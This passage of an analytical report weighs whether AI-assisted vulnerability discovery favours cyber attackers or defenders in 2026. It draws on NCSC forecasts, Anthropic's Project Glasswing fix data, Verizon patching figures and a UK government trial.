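Only the first two sources overlap for long. In 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw little change, while CrowdStrike saw attacks nearly double. Both could be right. CrowdStrike follows organised groups and spies, and mostly found them using AI to deceive people, while Hughes and colleagues say the forums they studied offered little direct insight into professional fraud.

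Hutchins and the NCSC are harder to reconcile, because he wrote in the month when the NCSC says the rise began. His account may have been accurate at the time but outdated within weeks. Most attackers may also still not use AI for intrusions, since those who do could remain a minority even after a large increase from a low level.

The timing is plausible because open-weight models, which had disappointed forum members, were only a few months behind the best closed models by the summer of 2026, and the frameworks meant attackers didn't have to work out how to direct them. Chatbot accounts were already widely traded on the forums in 2025, mostly for people who wanted cheap access. By November 2026, attackers were using resold access in real attacks.

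The frameworks automate the technical part of an attack, but they are still a long way from replacing a criminal gang. In the criminal economy that Hughes and colleagues describe, someone also has to negotiate with victims and collect the money.

The sources disagree more seriously about novices. Hughes and colleagues found that models benefited people who already had skills, but the attacker who breached 14 companies seems to have had few. The difference may come from the tools, since forum members mostly discussed chatbots and coding assistants, while the attacker used an agent that did the work for him. Repeating the forum study with 2026 data would help test this, but nobody has done so.

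### The official forecasts

The NCSC has made three forecasts about AI, using terms that the British government defines with rough probabilities. "Unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, "likely" about 55% to 75%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

The first, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, said in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. By January 2026 the forecast was hard to confirm. Hughes and colleagues had found no major disruption, and no obvious rise in attacks had appeared even by September 2026. The forecast may still have been correct, because it didn't specify the size of the increase, and a small one would be impossible to distinguish from changes with other causes.

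The second, from May 2025, looked ahead to 2027 and has been more accurate. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers exploit known weaknesses in unpatched systems, which is almost exactly what it reported in November 2026. It also expected criminals to adapt open models and commercial security-testing tools, which is close to what happened with the frameworks.

The 2025 forecast's worst judgement was probably about automation. It called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and said that skilled people would have to stay involved. The attack by the Russian-speaking group that Google reported may not contradict this, because it was automated but perhaps not advanced. "Unlikely" can also mean a 30% chance, and events with that chance happen fairly often. Still, a model can now go from a foothold to control of a well-protected test network without help, which would have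 been surprising under the forecast.

Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) says the Five Eyes agencies warned on 22 June that advanced models were likely to increase the risk over the coming months. The NCSC dates the marked rise it reports to less than three months later, so the agencies were right about the timing.

The newest forecast, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, runs to 2028. Its central judgement, as reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, is that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology on a large scale. The NCSC is particularly worried about critical infrastructure, and The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the agency considers China the best equipped to carry out such an attack. The headline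 is firmer than the forecast, in which "likely" leaves at least a one-in-four chance that the attacks won't happen.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI will probably make attackers faster and more efficient at pursuing their existing aims. The agency doesn't expect it to give them new ones. Old equipment is an easy target for such attackers because its weaknesses are public and often stay unfixed for years. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026).

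Attackers have been using agents against known weaknesses in several sectors since September, so part of the 2028 forecast already seems to be coming true. Whether they will do this on a large scale and against infrastructure is still uncertain. The NCSC published its annual review a week before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and a forecast written after that test might have been less cautious.

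## Whether defenders gain as much

An easier attack does more harm only if the weakness it relies on hasn't been fixed by the time an attacker tries to use it. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. So far, models have sped up finding weaknesses much more than fixing them, which favours attackers. Companies that write and run their own software seem to have kept up better than most.

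### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

An attacker who finds a flaw needs only a working exploit. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything and install it on every affected computer. Several people usually share this work. If the flaw is in a free software component that thousands of companies use, a volunteer may have to write the fix, and then every company has to test and install it.

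| Step | Who does it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Anyone with a capable model | Minutes for a forgotten key, longer for a subtle flaw |
| Confirmation | The finder or an outside security firm | No published average |
| Repair | The software's maker or volunteers | About two weeks for a serious flaw |
| Testing and installation | Every organisation that uses the software | 43 days |

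The two-week figure, from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is an average for serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. The 43-day figure is Verizon's median for flaws already under attack, so less urgent fixes probably take longer.

Suppose an attacker and a defender find the same flaw on the same day, and the attacker needs one day to build an exploit. With 14 days for repair and 43 for installation, a typical organisation is exposed for 56 days. Faster discovery doesn't shorten that period, but it does mean more such periods. The average number of serious flaws open at any time is

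flaws found per year × days exposed ÷ 365

If people find 10 flaws a year, about 1.5 are open at any time. If models raise that to 100 a year and each fix takes as long as before, about 15 are open. An attacker benefits from each discovery immediately, but a defender benefits only once the flaw is fixed.

Defenders who find a flaw first can repair it in secret, but publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers already use agents to read updates for such clues. A head start can therefore protect users during the 14 days of repair but not during the 43 days of installation. By convention, finders wait about 45 days after a fix appears before they publish the details, but this delay gives users little protection if a model can work out the details from the fix.

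The exception is software whose maker can install the fix for everyone, such as a website or a browser that updates itself.

### What early access achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The programme later grew by about 150 organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

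Anthropic also searched open-source software for flaws itself and reported what it found to each project's maintainers. Its public dashboard shows the progress of the repairs. A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
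| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number left unfixed tripled. Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Some of the reports on the list will be false alarms, because Anthropic sent more than 3,200 of them without an outside check, and maintainers may reasonably decide that others don't matter. Anthropic also removed many duplicates in November, which makes the figures for the two dates slightly hard to compare. But its models had produced nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, judging 94% of those to be real.

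Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, while the detailed ledger behind it showed only 202. Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Garrity also doubted the reported share of flaws that were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. That objection is weaker, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry can count as withdrawn just because somebody edited its details.

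In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about so few fixes and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. A shortage of people seems enough to explain the low number, since several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies repaired their own code much faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with about 23 a week on the open-source list. The ratio means little because Anthropic sells the product and doesn't say how serious those flaws were. Still, its explanation that a company can repair its own code without waiting for a volunteer is convincing.

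### The British government's trial

In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the UK government reports the results of testing models on its own public code in 2026. Teams from nine organisations met weekly for a month and built their own tools around leading models. One team had a series of AI agents challenge each other's conclusions. Another ran ordinary scanning programs first and gave their results to a model.

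They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some of the critical weaknesses could have let an outsider get past a login, reach private data or run code. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The £32 leaves out staff time. If a person spent two hours on each finding at £40 an hour, that would add about £32,600, or two and a half times the cost of the tokens. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had protections in place, but the published account doesn't include the number of new findings or how long the repairs took. The government concluded that teams need to filter the results carefully, because agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them.

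An attacker could have searched the same public code for roughly the same price. The government did well because it searched first, owned the code and had people available to fix it.

### Why installation is so slow

Organisations were falling behind on fixing flaws before models added to the work. CyberScoop reports that the share of known exploited flaws that organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed fell from 38% to 26% in a year, while the median time to fix them rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11, and even in strong security programmes 60% to 70% were still open after a week, according to CISO Platform.

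Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations made 63.7 million individual repairs in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the number of repairs needed rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, though some of that increase may come from scanning more machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) quotes Verizon's comparison of the situation to a treadmill that is speeding up. Abbasi's company supplied the repair data.

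AI-assisted searching can't explain this, because the data predate its rapid growth, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out. Slow installation of fixes is also an old problem. MalwareTech estimated that WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers in 2017, about two months after Microsoft released a fix for supported versions of Windows.

In May 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

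### When the fix causes the damage

Installing fixes faster has its own risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack.

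Only the NSA's outage has a clear connection with urgent security fixes. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the repairs, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its outage, and partly blamed a defect in a network fix. It had begun installing that fix in the summer, which doesn't suggest a rushed response. Apple blamed an internal update but didn't say that it concerned security.

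The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI is already causing widespread disruption through hurried patching, but they do show why administrators hesitate to patch. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that company boards have neglected reliability and finds the outages more frightening because they were not attacks.

Whether to test a fix first depends on how quickly attackers are likely to arrive. Suppose five days of testing reduce the chance of a £100,000 outage from 2% to 0.5%. Testing then saves £1,500 on average. If each day of delay carries a 0.01% chance of a £1 million intrusion, the five days cost £500, so testing is worthwhile. If AI makes intrusion ten times as likely, they cost £5,000, and the organisation should install the fix immediately and accept more outages. (All these figures are invented.)

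Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC recommends updating by default, except on systems where a failure could endanger people.

### Why officials expect attackers to gain more

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that attackers' problems are mostly technical, while defenders' are mostly political. As Martin summarises the argument, an exploit either works or doesn't, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from, but defence often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each defensive action and answer for it.

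Chismon's argument assumes that defenders can't yet trust agents to change live systems. That seems right for running a network, but much less so for writing software. A programmer can test a fix on a copy before anyone depends on it, and if the exploit stops working, that is a fairly clear sign that the fix succeeded. The argument therefore applies better to a hospital that has to install an update than to the company that writes it.

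Rescorla (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term, because attackers with similar tools will probably find the same flaws and use them before organisations can install fixes. He doesn't think Mozilla's success contradicts this, because Mozilla had access to Mythos before attackers did.

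His argument depends on attackers getting comparable models before defenders finish fixing the flaws. The evidence supports this for open-source software. By December 2026, an open-weight model could hack about as well as Anthropic's best model from June, and a month earlier most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed.

### Why others expect defenders to win

Rescorla also describes the opposing argument from Holley of Mozilla that a program contains a finite number of defects, so defenders with good enough tools can eventually remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may be true in the long run. Anthropic likewise expects a dangerous period followed by much safer software.

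For Holley's argument to work, defenders have to remove nearly all the flaws a model can find. Suppose they have fixed 90% of them, and an attacker's model turns up 10 of the original flaws at random. The chance that all 10 are already fixed is

0.9^10 = 35%

so the attacker still has a 65% chance of finding a way in. If defenders have fixed 99%, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%. Programmers also have to stop adding new flaws as fast as they remove old ones, which means checking code before release.

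There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and Rescorla notes that maintainers are receiving duplicate reports. This overlap means that attackers will find many of the flaws that defenders find, but also that each repair removes a flaw an attacker would probably have found.

Defenders could also replace old code altogether. Languages such as Rust prevent whole classes of memory errors, but rewriting a large program used to cost too much. Rescorla describes a recent case in which an AI model helped move a widely used programming tool to Rust in under two weeks. He isn't sure that such rewrites are safer, because people can't easily review that much new code.

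The two forecasts mostly cover different periods, so Holley could be right about the 2030s and the NCSC about 2027. Installing patches faster would shorten the interim more than better methods of finding vulnerabilities would, because finding them is no longer the slow part.

### Who is left exposed

Small organisations that run their own servers are in the weakest position, because they often have nobody whose job is to install fixes. In its May 2025 forecast, the NCSC expected a growing divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that don't. A small company that rents its email and accounting software is better off, because the supplier installs the fixes. The company still has to protect its passwords, and it depends on the supplier's security.

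Defenders gain nothing from searching for flaws in equipment that no longer receives fixes. If a model finds a flaw in such a machine, the machine stays exposed until its owner replaces it. The designers of much industrial equipment also didn't consider security, as GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, noted in an interview with BCS, the British computing society. Rescorla adds that many operators of critical systems, such as hospitals and water companies, have too little money and too few staff to improve them quickly.

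Programs with few users may lose the protection of obscurity, since they become worth attacking when attacks take less work to prepare. Early-access programmes start with widely used software. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects chosen on that basis, which leaves out programs such as a booking system that a local programmer sold to 40 dentists. If the programmer doesn't search it for vulnerabilities, an attacker may be the first to do so.

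### Would good practice be enough?

According to Martin, the NCSC said in November 2026 that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen in AI-assisted attacks. It meant measures such as installing fixes, removing forgotten keys and protecting exposed services. NCSC New Zealand (2026) also considers effective security controls the best defence against newly found flaws.

Older figures on exploited flaws support the claim. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the main public catalogue gained more than 40,000 flaws in 2025. The US government's list of exploited flaws gained about 400, and only around 40 of those were unknown when attackers first used them. So defenders had some warning of roughly 90% of the exploited flaws. The firewall attacker who broke into 600 devices also repeatedly failed against organisations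 that had installed their fixes.

But these figures count flaws, not victims, and one unknown flaw can affect thousands of organisations. The NCSC's claim also covers only the attacks it has seen, and it is least likely to see attackers who use unknown flaws quietly. The Zero Energy test doesn't settle this, because that network lacked recent fixes and so didn't follow best practice either.

The claim is probably right about the noisy attacks of autumn 2026. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because many organisations don't follow best practice, as the NCSC itself acknowledges in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. In Verizon's data, even flaws that attackers were already using were usually not fully fixed.

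Some good practice costs almost nothing, such as turning on automatic updates or requiring a second identity check at login. Installing fixes within hours is expensive for an organisation that can't automate the work, because someone must always be on duty. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least five employees working 37.5 hours each, and at £40,000 a year their salaries come to £200,000. A bank could easily afford that, but a ten-person firm couldn't. The small firm would usually do better to let its software update automatically and put up with an occasional outage.

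Neither approach works for a machine whose maker has stopped issuing fixes. Its owner has to replace it or disconnect it from the internet, and disconnecting it may be impossible if it was designed for remote operation. NCSC's *Cyber chief* calls for urgent investment in resilience, but the organisations that most need it often kept old equipment because they couldn't afford to replace it.
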